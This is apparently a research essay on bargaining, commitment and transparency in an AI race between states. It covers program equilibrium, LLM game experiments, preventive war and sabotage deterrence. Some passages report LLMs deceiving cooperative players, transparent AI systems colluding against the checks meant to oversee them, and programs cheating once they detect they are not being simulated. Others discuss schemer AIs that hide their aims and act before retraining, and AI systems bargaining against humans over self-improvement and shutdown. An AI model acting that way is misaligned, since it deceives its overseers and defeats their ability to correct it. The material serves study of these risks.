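### Disclosure on condition

Kalai and colleagues do not model private information. In the earlier example, A could have avoided a race with a strong B by promising to demand only 35 once B had proved its strength, but B had no reason to trust the promise.

DiGiovanni and Clifton make the problem harder by giving the secretive party a weak point. In their example, one country could let inspectors assess its army, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is vulnerable to a sneak attack. Its rival won't attack without knowing the place, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a correct one, but it will attack once it knows. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if the rival thinks that country is probably weak, they fight.

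If an attack on the weak point reduces B's payoff by 15 in the earlier example, a strong B will not open up unconditionally. A would demand 40 and then attack, leaving B with 60 − 15 = 45, whereas racing gives B 60.

Now suppose A and B act through programs, and B's program releases the evidence only if A's program is already bound to demand no more than 35 from a strong B and not to exploit the weak point. This makes A's promise binding, so A and a strong B both do better than before and avoid the race. A learns where the weak point is but can no longer exploit it.

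DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, in a wide class of games with conditional disclosure, any feasible outcome is an equilibrium if it gives each party, whatever its private information, at least what it could expect if all the others punished it. Each party submits a device that checks the others' devices. If they all match the agreed set, the device discloses its party's information and plays its part in the deal. If one party submits a different device, the others' devices share their information among themselves, keep it from that party and punish that party.

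Françoise Forges had extended the commitment theorem to private information in 2013, but the parties in her model could not prove anything about themselves. They could therefore reach only deals that gave nobody a reason to lie, and such deals often waste possible gains, as in Myerson and Satterthwaite's case of a buyer and a seller. Conditional disclosure removes that restriction because a weak B can't pass itself off as strong.

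The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Each party can prove the exact facts about itself or stay silent, and can't forge the proof.
- Each party can bind itself to a device that settles both what it does and what it reveals, depending on the other devices, and can't override the device later.
- The devices can recognise one another.
- The parties begin with the same probabilities for one another's private facts.
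- They can all see a random signal that nobody can manipulate.
- They choose their devices simultaneously and independently, and each maximises its own expected payoff.

The list doesn't include a mediator or a court, which is why the approach appeals to rival states. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither institutions nor AI systems have these abilities today, and they present the result as an ideal standard.

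They also give a version in ordinary code, which extends Oesterheld's program and so does not require identical devices. It is an approximate equilibrium, in which a cheat can gain a little. Their formula limits the gain to about 2 if the largest possible payoff is 100 and ε is 1%. The programs sometimes restrain themselves or disclose unconditionally, so a cheat will occasionally get a secret without giving anything in return. The design also prevents each program from detecting how deep in the chain of simulations it is running, because a program that could detect that it was being simulated could cooperate there and cheat in the real game.

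### Why the parties may miss the efficient equilibrium

The theorem establishes that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that A and B will reach it. The proof takes as given a particular deal and a matching device for each party, and shows that no party gains by switching to another device.

Suppose A's device is built for a 60 to 40 split and B's for 55 to 45. Both parties would do better under either split than in a race, but because the devices don't match, each treats the other as a deviator and they race. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that parties will need either to coordinate on a target or to be flexible about which one they accept. More flexible programs help with differences in code, but they may still be bound to refuse a demand even when they can read it perfectly.

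### Experiments with language models

For a long time, programs were bad at reading each other. In an open tournament in 2013, entrants submitted programs that received their opponents' source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly. Language models have made it easier to test systems that read each other's decision procedures.

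Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether models understand strategic code. They took 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering correctly for 88.0% of programs after the researchers removed the comments and replaced the informative class names. It still got 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code.

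An error rate of 12% can still leave both parties with an incentive to cooperate. Suppose A and B each submit a program that restrains if it classifies the other as a conditional cooperator, and that each classification is right 88% of the time, independently of the other. With the payoffs above, each party averages about 3.65. A party whose program always races, and is mistaken for a conditional cooperator 12% of the time, averages 2.36. Always racing gives a higher average only if that mistake happens more than about 55% of the time. But a hostile government might write its program to deceive a language model, which the 239 programs weren't written to do.

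Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some players to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. They ran ten matches for every pairing, each lasting ten stages. At each stage, both players wrote a program after seeing their opponent's previous one, and the two programs read each other's code and played ten rounds. The score-maximisers and the deceivers exploited the cooperative players, though only moderately.

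Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, plain score-maximisers displaced all other types.

These results are weak evidence for program equilibrium, because the underlying games were repeated, and repetition can sustain cooperation even when players don't read each other's code. The programs seem to have come to rely on repetition, since they used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler.

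In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had language models revise a program in response to the other player's code. They report success in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Players in such games mostly want the same thing, so these games are an easier test than a dispute over who controls transformative AI.

Glass used nine short prose documents instead of code, each describing a strategy for dividing 60 units with another player. For each pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided whether the first player would share equally or keep everything. The strategy that shared only with players who would share with it came first with 59.1 points, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 judged the same 81 pairings and agreed with the original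 decisions 97.5% and 96.3% of the time, respectively.

Glass's scoring favored conditional cooperation because each additional unit is worth less to a player, so receiving a share gains a player about five times what it loses by giving one. The judge also applied every strategy faithfully, so no player could publish one document and follow another. Even under these conditions, everyone always taking was an equilibrium. And when two players would each share only if the other would, their documents allow either both sharing or both taking. The judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than to the strategies. Governments would have no such judge unless they agreed on one.

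Models may also cooperate when they know far less about the other side than its full decision procedure. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their counterpart was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six of the nine went from never cooperating at a similarity score of 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

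The models often reasoned that a similar counterpart would probably make the same choice they did. That reasoning can support cooperation if the similarity is real, but how the researchers had calculated the similarity score made little difference to the models' choices. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A rival could exploit such a model by faking a high score.

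Duclaux and colleagues modelled partial transparency. When programs playing the prisoner's dilemma could see more of each other, they sustained more cooperation, and a simulated evolutionary process selected more of it. The researchers treat this as a danger because developers often set AI systems to check one another's work, and systems that can read each other may be able to collude, striking a successful bargain at the expense of the people who rely on those checks.

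### Does the disclosed code control anything?

All the theorems assume that the program a party discloses is the one that makes its decisions. Duclaux and colleagues consider what happens if each party can replace its program with another that looks the same to its counterpart but takes whatever action the party prefers. They show that, leaving aside randomised choices, programs can then sustain only the equilibria of the ordinary game, so both parties race in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing a program from outside has the same weakness, because a party can cheat on any input the testers didn't try, unless the program can't tell a test from real use.

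Remote attestation, a technique from computer security, offers a partial answer. A chip produces a signed record of the software it has loaded. If B trusts the chip, B can use this record to check that the chip is running A's negotiating program. But B also needs to know that the program controls A's data centres and that A's government can't overrule it. To make the commitment binding, the government would have to give up its power to overrule the program, and it may well prefer no deal.

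Showing the code is also risky because B may be able to read A's secrets in it before A has learned anything about B. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the decision rule separate from the private information, so that a party can show the rule without revealing the information. They also propose a secure box in which copies of two AI systems inspect each other completely. The copies report only what both sides' devices permit, and if one tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. This protects the secrets if both sides trust the box, but they would still have to verify that the copies matched the originals.

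Parties that can't bind themselves could rely on an outside mediator or a contract. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for cooperation among language models, includes mediators whose complete plans are public and contracts that divide the benefits of cooperation. The models propose these arrangements and vote on which to use. States would still need somebody to enforce them.

### Can anyone read the code?

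Lin and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that, for essentially any question about what programs do, rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program. A and B can partly avoid this problem because they only need to understand each other's programs, and they can deliberately write programs that are easy to check. If one party submits an unreadable program, the other can race.

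The harder problem, which Torges raised, is that modern AI systems aren't written this way. Lin and colleagues avoid it by having the models write their strategies as ordinary code, but this helps only if the code makes the final decision, not the model that wrote it. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained systems will understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate. US and Chinese developers might therefore need to agree on how to design their systems before those systems could negotiate with each other.

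Better AI may not remove every limit on transparency. Clifton suggests that a very complex civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that one could learn it only by running expensive simulations of the civilisation. Each side might also struggle to verify that the other had disclosed its real private information rather than a convincing substitute.

### Pressure to act before the tools exist

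Even if AI systems eventually have all these abilities, the dangerous period may come first. Clifton describes systems that can't yet read each other but could design successors that can. If that work is slow and difficult, a system that stops to do it may fall critically behind a rival that doesn't. Systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival or build a transparent successor. They would then be hardly better than people at solving problems of information and commitment.

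Developers could reduce the delay by building readable negotiating systems before anyone needs them, and by sharing the designs so that neither side pays for them alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their work partly as a guide to what such research should aim for. Clifton is more cautious about partial progress, because only somewhat more credible commitments might encourage parties to make more threats. Any agreement to build these systems jointly would also have to be made before they exist, when governments must still rely on ordinary promises.

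## The view that commitment fails when power is shifting

Ordinary promises are hardest to rely on when one side is about to become much stronger than the other. Fearon argues that this commitment problem can lead two states to fight even if they agree completely about who would win.

Better information can even bring a war closer. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain before the Second World War. For much of the 1930s, British leaders did not know how much Hitler wanted, and they and the French made him increasingly large concessions. By August 1939 they had a much clearer idea, and they preferred fighting to giving him what he wanted. Powell also doubts that hidden information can explain long wars. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows the other's strength and resolve quite well, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945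 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

### Why B's promise is worthless

Suppose A is ahead in AI, but B is growing faster and will soon overtake it. They have 100 to divide now and another 100 later. If they fight now, the winner takes all 200, but each side loses 10 from the fighting. A would win with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to A and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to B. Any split of the 200 that gives A between 110 and 130 would therefore leave both at least as well off as fighting.

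If they wait, A's chance of winning falls to 0.1. Fighting over the second 100 would then be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to A, so B would offer nothing and A would have to accept. The most A can get without fighting is therefore the whole of the first 100. That is 10 less than A expects from fighting now, so A fights.

B would gladly promise A 15 of the second 100. A would end up with 115 and B with 85, each 5 to 15 better off than after a fight. But both know that B will have no reason to keep the promise when the second 100 is divided. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem between states. Both sides would like a guarantee that the rising state won't exploit its position, but they know the guarantee would be worthless once that state was dominant. Political scientists call the resulting war a preventive war.

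As Fearon points out, a declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept, so A's motive isn't fear that B will attack later. Nor does A need to think badly of B, since almost anyone in B's position would be tempted to renegotiate. A also has a commitment problem. If A could commit to fighting in the second period unless B honored the deal, B would honor it. But by then A would gain nothing from fighting, so the threat isn't credible.

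### Powell's condition

Powell generalises the example. Let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what A and B could each secure by fighting in period t, and let V(t) be the value of everything they have left to divide. B is the rising side, and δ is the discount factor. Bargaining must break down if

δM_B(t + 1) − M_B(t) > V(t) − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)].

The left side is the growth in B's power over one period. The right side is the surplus from peace, which a fight would waste. If B's power grows by more than this surplus in one period, the parties will fight even though they are fully informed.

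The condition follows from a limit on what B can promise. B will never accept less in the future than it could then get by fighting, so the most it can credibly promise A is the remainder. If that remainder plus everything B can hand over today is less than A would get by fighting now, B cannot make a credible offer that A would accept.

The example above does not meet this condition, because B's power grows by only 10, from 70 to 80, while a fight would waste 20. B could accept leaving A 20 in the second period, which would make peace worth up to 120 to A. A fights only because B will set the later terms and will leave A nothing. But if A's chance of winning today were 0.7, fighting would be worth 130 to A and 50 to B. B's power would then grow by 30, which is more than the 20 wasted by a fight, and the two would fight no matter who set the later terms.

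Powell's condition becomes simpler in a version with no last period, where the parties are very patient and power shifts only once. If fighting destroys a fraction d of what the parties are fighting over and B's chance of winning rises by Δ, the declining side fights when Δ(1 − d) > d. A fight that destroys 10% of the value is worthwhile if the shift is larger than about 11 percentage points. If it destroys 20%, the shift has to exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half, no shift is large enough. For AI, d is the fraction that a preventive attack would destroy. A nuclear exchange might destroy far more than half of the value, but a cyberattack on a data centre might destroy very little.

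Patience makes this problem worse, because a declining state has more to lose by waiting if it cares about the future. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, governments that cared about the future could keep an agreement that impatient ones would break.

### Where AI would shift power

If AI systems speed up AI research, a small lead may grow into a large one. The side that falls behind is then the declining side, even if it is growing quickly in absolute terms. It might be content to let its rival build superintelligence first if it could be sure of a decent share of the benefits afterwards, because the alternative could be a nuclear war. The leader could promise such a share. Normally a state that breaks a treaty risks losing trade and allies, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore those penalties.

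Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and Finland and the Soviet Union went to war. A government that gives way on access to advanced chips will likewise face a stronger rival in the next negotiation.

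Some concessions that shift power are still possible. Powell describes a later model in which Fearon found that states never fight over territory if each small transfer changes the odds of victory only a little. Instead, one side keeps giving up territory and the other keeps accepting it. Bargaining can break down when a small transfer changes the odds a lot, as giving up a mountain pass might. Powell shows that if war destroys a constant share of the benefits, the change has to be fairly large, about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10%. Selling a rival a few thousand more chips probably wouldn't change the odds that much, but handing over the weights of the most capable model (the learned numbers that make it work) might.

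An advantage to striking first creates another kind of shift. Suppose A and B are bargaining over a prize worth 100, and a fight would cost each of them 10. A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first but only 0.45 if B did. A can then expect 65 from striking first and B can expect 45, which add up to more than the prize, so no split satisfies both. Each would still prefer many splits to a fight that both started at once. But a side that keeps bargaining gives the other a chance to strike first, and Powell treats this as a sudden loss of power.

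Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been enough to cause a war. Even in July 1914, European leaders with extreme views about the value of attacking first did not conclude that somebody would have to attack whatever the diplomats agreed. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve. Weapons that make wars more decisive without favouring the attacker could make war less likely, because they raise the risk of total defeat for both sides.

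Power can also shift inside a country. Suppose a race destroys 10% of a prize worth 100, and A wins with probability 0.6. If A were a single person, it would accept any share above 54, and B could offer up to 64. But suppose A's leaders enjoy 70% of the country's share while in office and 30% out of office. They have an even chance of staying in office after a deal and a 90% chance after winning the race, and they get nothing if A loses. A deal that gives A a share of x is worth 0.5x to them, and the race is worth about 35.6. They will refuse anything below 71, which is more than B would offer, so no deal is possible even if B knows all of this. The example follows a model of Powell's, in which the opposition can't credibly promise to look after leaders who make peace and then lose power.

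### A prize that nobody can divide

Even if nobody can split a decisive strategic advantage, the two sides can still negotiate a lottery for it. Powell argues that fighting over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and a wasteful one. In the original one-period example, drawing lots with the same odds would give A 60 on average instead of 50, and B 40 instead of 30. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which two firms will prefer to a lawsuit if it costs less and gives them about the same chances.

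But as Clifton observed, nothing makes the loser of a lottery concede. If B loses the draw, it can still get 30 by racing, which is why Powell counts indivisibility as a commitment problem. He makes the same argument about leaders who enjoy risk, since they too would prefer a harmless lottery to a destructive one with the same odds.

The winner could get the loser to accept the result by paying it. If A wins the draw, it can pay B 30, and if B wins, it can pay A 50. Neither loser then gains by racing. On average A gets 62 and B gets 38, which is better for both than racing. This requires something divisible to pay with, though money or other concessions may do. The winner must also pay before it takes up the prize, because a state that already has a decisive strategic advantage doesn't need to pay anyone.

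### What happens in the laboratory

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley tested Fearon's argument on 72 students. Pairs of students divided a sum worth $1 in each period. One proposed a split, and the other could accept it, or reject it and trigger a lottery that cost each of them 20 cents. The winner took the whole sum in every remaining period. The proposer's chance of winning was 30% in the first period and 70% from the second period on, so the responder had a reason to reject the first offer. Everyone knew all the odds and costs.

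Tingley varied only how likely the game was to continue after each period. The theory predicts that responders will reject every offer in the first period if that chance is 70%, but accept any offer of at least 73 cents if it is 30%. Each student played against 11 others and then went through the whole set again.

| First-period offers rejected | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
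|---|---|---|
| First set, all offers | 55% | 54% |
| Second set, all offers | 51% | 63% |
| First set, offers of 70 cents or more | 24% | 43% |
| Second set, offers of 70 cents or more | 35% | 61% |

The gap across all offers in the second set is only weak evidence, with a one-sided p-value of 0.08. The gaps for generous offers are more convincing and are the better test, because the theory predicts that low offers will fail in both groups. A longer future made fights more common, at least once the students had some practice.

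The students were still more peaceful than the theory predicts. In the second set, when the game was likely to continue, they accepted more than a third of first-period offers, although the proposer could not credibly promise anything about later periods. Perhaps they expected some restraint from the other player, or hadn't fully worked out the game. Tingley leans towards the second explanation, because behaviour moved closer to the prediction as the students gained experience. Governments have more experience than the students, but they can also make promises in ways that the anonymous students could not.

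*Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015) bears more directly on transparency, because its experiments varied both private information and the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict. When power was shifting, conflict was about as common with private information as without it. The difference was not statistically significant, though a larger experiment might find an effect. We would expect this result if removing secrets does little good while the parties still can't make binding promises.

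### Deals between people and AI systems

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same theory to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly human-level. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and vastly stronger ones would have no need to bargain. Goldstein expects such roughly human-level systems to keep gaining power because more data and computing power predictably improve AI, some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and AI can increasingly help to improve AI. Humanity would then be the declining side, with a reason to act before it was too late. The systems might anticipate this and act first.

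Two of the most likely subjects of negotiation would themselves shift power. AI systems might want the right to improve themselves, and people might want to be able to switch them off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would make the systems somewhat stronger. This seems too pessimistic given Fearon's result about small transfers, which Goldstein accepts elsewhere. A limited right might be negotiable if the gain in power were small and gradual. Sudden jumps in ability are the greater obstacle, although a jump in a test score does not necessarily mean a jump in the chance of winning a conflict.

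Unlike AI systems as a group, an individual system is probably losing power, because its developer may soon retrain or replace it. A system with hidden aims may therefore be tempted to act early, even if its chances are poor. Several researchers have proposed paying such systems to reveal their aims instead. Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris argued for this in *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), where a schemer is an AI system that pretends to share its developer's goals.

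A modest reward could be enough to get a system to confess, even if it doubts that the developer will deliver. Suppose a system has a 3% chance of achieving something it values at 100 by acting in secret, and gets nothing if it fails. Acting in secret is then worth 3 on average. If its developer offers a reward worth 10 for a confession, and the system thinks the developer will keep that promise with probability r, confessing is worth 10r. The system should therefore confess if r is above 0.3. If better monitoring reduced its chance of success to 1%, r would only need to be above 0.1.

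Even so, the system has good reasons for doubt. If it confesses, the developer learns what to retrain, so the system gives up its leverage before it receives anything. It also can't own money or sue. The developer controls nearly everything the system sees, and developers routinely test models with invented situations, so a real offer may look like another test. The developer, in turn, may not be able to tell a full confession from a partial one, and a harmless system might invent bad aims to collect the reward.

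A developer could make its promise more believable by giving the money to an independent trustee in advance, never making false offers of this kind in tests, and building a public record of paying. Later models would learn about that record in training, so a developer that wanted to make deals with them would have a reason to protect it. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish offered one of Anthropic's Claude models a way to object to its training, and promised to spend money on causes it chose. This is a start on such a record, but a few small payments are weak evidence of what a company would do if the sum were large or the system had tried to cause serious harm.

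In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. Courts could then enforce bargains against both people and AI systems, and both sides would lose profitable trade by fighting. This deals well with a company that wants to cheat a system it owns, but less well with a large shift in power. A legislature can repeal the rights while people are still in charge, and AI systems that no longer needed human trade or feared human courts could ignore their contracts. Legal rights are therefore most useful while each side still needs the other.

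### Making the shift smaller

The problem comes from the size of the power shift, so the parties could try to make the shift smaller. In the earlier case, A has a 0.7 chance of winning today and fighting is worth 130 to A. For that case, the table shows the most A could get from peace, depending on how far its chances of winning fall and who sets the terms in the second period.

| A's chance of winning later | Peace is worth at most, if B sets the later terms | Peace is worth at most, if A sets the later terms |
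|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 130 |
| 0.4 | 130 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 170 |

If A's later chance is below 0.2, the two will fight. If it is at least 0.4, B can always offer enough to prevent a fight. Goldstein similarly suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities. A cap needs inspectors, so conduct transparency helps here even though the original problem wasn't a lack of information. But B also has to agree to the cap, and to keep to it when growing faster would benefit it.

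B could also compensate A for the shift in power by making A stronger. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this makes an attack on it less attractive. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some as well. B could send A enough chips to keep A's later chance of winning at 0.4, so that A could defend its share without having to trust B. But much of the strength in AI comes from knowledge, which is hard to transfer in exact amounts. A transfer that is too small won't prevent the fight, and one that is too large makes B the declining side. Transfers may also bring both sides closer to systems that neither can control.

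Staged exchange limits how much either side has to trust the other with at once. B might deliver some chips, A might then lift a trade restriction, and the two would continue in turn. If B stops, A loses only what it gave up in the latest step. B must make its concessions before it gains power, so the steps have to keep pace with AI development. Negotiators who meet twice a year may be too slow. The last step is also a problem, because whoever benefits from it has no further reason to cooperate. If both sides can predict which step will be last, they may start to withhold concessions well before they reach it.

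The safest arrangement needs no promises, because each side prefers to keep it at every stage. Nuclear weapons might make such an arrangement possible. If Fearon is right that AGI will leave the great powers vulnerable to each other's arsenals, a war will stay very destructive however far one side pulls ahead. Suppose it would do 60 worth of damage to each side instead of 10. Fighting now is then worth only 80 to A. B can let A have up to 100 today, so A will accept peace even if B concedes nothing later. The argument fails if superintelligence could disable the arsenals, and even the possibility of that could frighten a government.

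Other proposals would build the promise into the technology, for instance by designing a superintelligent system to refuse to help its own country dominate others. Rivals would have to verify that the system would really refuse and that nobody could train the refusal away, which brings back the problems of reading an AI system's decision procedure.

### When the rising side chooses to rise

The argument so far takes B's growth as given. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's *Known Unknowns* (2014) objects that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme, which a state can decide not to make. If its rival can see the investment and would attack in response, the state usually does better not to invest.

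When A has a 0.7 chance today, B gets 50 if it starts to build up and A attacks. If B doesn't build up, A's chance stays at 0.7 in both periods, and a deal can give B anything from 50 to 70. B therefore has no reason to build up openly. But it might do so in secret, and A, knowing this, might attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly a response to weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

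The best reply to the claim that transparency can't help when power is shifting is that a large training run or a new chip factory is a choice. If A can see B making that choice, A can respond before the balance of power changes. But this only works if A can stop B without unacceptable losses. It also works less well for growth that has ordinary commercial uses, because B would have to give up profits as well as power.

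### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose something close to this for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centres if necessary. Each state knows this, so none tries. MAIM requires no promise from the rising side, because the others keep the ability to stop it. *AI 2040* has a related idea, mutually assured compute destruction.

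The main objection is that progress in AI is hard to observe. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show which algorithms are running in it or how capable an unreleased model is. Spies in the right place might find out. From outside, a bid for superintelligence may look much like the training of an ordinary commercial model.

Suppose A's intelligence services would detect 80% of B's bids and raise an alarm 20% of the time when there is no bid. If A initially thinks there is a 10% chance that B is making a bid, an alarm raises that to only about 31%. If A attacked on such alarms, more than two-thirds of its attacks would hit a rival that was not making a bid.

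Errors weaken deterrence as well. Suppose B would gain 40 from a successful bid and lose 50 if sabotaged, whether or not it was making a bid. With the figures above, a bid is worth 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 50 = −32 on average, and restraint is worth −0.2 × 50 = −10, so B holds back. If A detected only half of all bids and raised false alarms 30% of the time, a bid would be worth −5 and restraint −15. B would then do better to make a bid, because A might well sabotage B even if B held back. Deterrence by sabotage therefore depends on transparency, even though it was supposed to make transparency less important.

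It's also unclear how much an attack would settle. In Powell's model, fighting fixes each side's share for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) criticise theories of this kind for not adequately explaining how war leads back to peace. If the losing side survives, it can start to grow again, and the commitment problem returns. Sabotage might destroy B's chips, but B's researchers would keep their knowledge. In the example, if a fight decided only who got the first 100, it would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A. Adding the most that B could credibly leave it later would bring A's total to 80, so A would do better by taking the first 100 in peace. A short delay is therefore a weak reason to attack, and probably a weak deterrent too.

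A's remaining option is to stay ready to attack again for as long as B could rebuild. Powell points out that most models of war leave out the cost of staying ready, and that a state may come to prefer one decisive war to paying that cost forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country would then have a duty to start the war at the best available moment.

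## How transparency can make a deal harder to reach

Reliable inspection would spare A much of the cost of staying ready to attack, but it can also do harm. Two developers who learn that they are evenly matched may both cut corners on safety. An inspector looking for cheating may also learn what to attack. And once a party can prove its strength, rivals may assume it is weak if it doesn't.

### Learning that the race is close

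*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models how information affects safety when several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability x between 0 and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its performance is x − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival wins safely, where η measures enmity between the teams. If η is 0.9, a team gets only 0.1 when a rival wins safely.

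In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, the teams may know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They found that when enmity between the teams is high, the race can become more dangerous as the teams learn more.

Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities, and one leads by Δ. The trailing team can win by setting its safety slightly more than Δ below the leader's. It gains from doing so only if it values a less safe victory more than a safer defeat, which it does when the leader's safety is above Δ/η. The leader therefore keeps its safety at Δ/η, or at 1 if its lead is larger than η. If η is 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.45 sets its safety at 0.5, but a leader ahead by 0.09 sets it at only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

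A team with capability x that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of x/(1 + η), up to a maximum of 1. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 3, and two teams have capabilities of 2 and 2.09. While neither knows the other's capability, both choose the maximum safety level. Once they learn each other's capabilities, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1.

Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is about 27% when both capabilities are public and 13% when each team knows only its own. Knowing a rival's capability can still make a team more careful in some cases. A team with a capability of 1.14 would choose a safety level of 0.6 if it knew nothing about its rival, but would take every precaution if it knew that the rival's capability was 0.19.

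### How much luck decides

In that model the smallest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If two states have performances k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The decisiveness of the race, m, determines how much a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance if m is 5 and a 73% chance if m is 10. If m is 0, each side has a 50% chance whatever the lead. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100%, as in the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described.

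With η at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the effect of openness changes sign when m is about 6. Their equations give roughly these chances of disaster on either side of that threshold:

| Decisiveness | Neither state knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | 1% | 40% | 39% |
| m = 10 | 11% | 47% | 52% |

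When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety gives a state less of an advantage. Two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 0.22 when m is 10, but 0.44 when m is 5 and luck matters more. States that don't know each other's capability raise their safety level less, because a weak one still fears that it is behind and cuts corners. Even so, transparency lowers the risk by only about one percentage point when m is 5, and raises it by about five when m is 10. The risk is by far the lowest when states don't know their own capability, but developers can hardly avoid testing their own models.

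Nobody knows how decisive the race for transformative AI is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness (m) to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, and low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. If developers can reach transformative AI by scaling up their existing systems, exchanging test scores is riskier than it would be if they still needed a breakthrough.

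The historical cases suggest that transparency can either speed up a race or slow it down. The Soviet Union revealed its capabilities by launching Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. But in the same period, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missiles he did not have. American planners believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly, and by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would have slowed that race. These cases are weak evidence for the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

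Neither model lets the teams make a deal. If they could, a more dangerous race should widen the range of deals both would accept, because it is worse for both sides. If A and B are already negotiating, learning that they are level in the race might help them agree. The harm comes if the talks fail, or if both sides cut their precautions while the talks drag on.

A and B could therefore agree on minimum safety standards first and exchange scores afterwards. But they would then negotiate those standards without knowing each other's strength, and A might again demand too much from a strong B. Alternatively, an intermediary could see both scores and make an announcement only if one side was far ahead. This would reassure rivals who were far apart, but if the intermediary said nothing, the two would know that their scores were close.

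### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Arms control is rare, even though two states that limit their weapons can keep the same balance of power for less money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, or the inspected state will cheat, but what they see may also help their own side win a war. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to prevent cheating would reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better by using what it learned than by keeping the deal.

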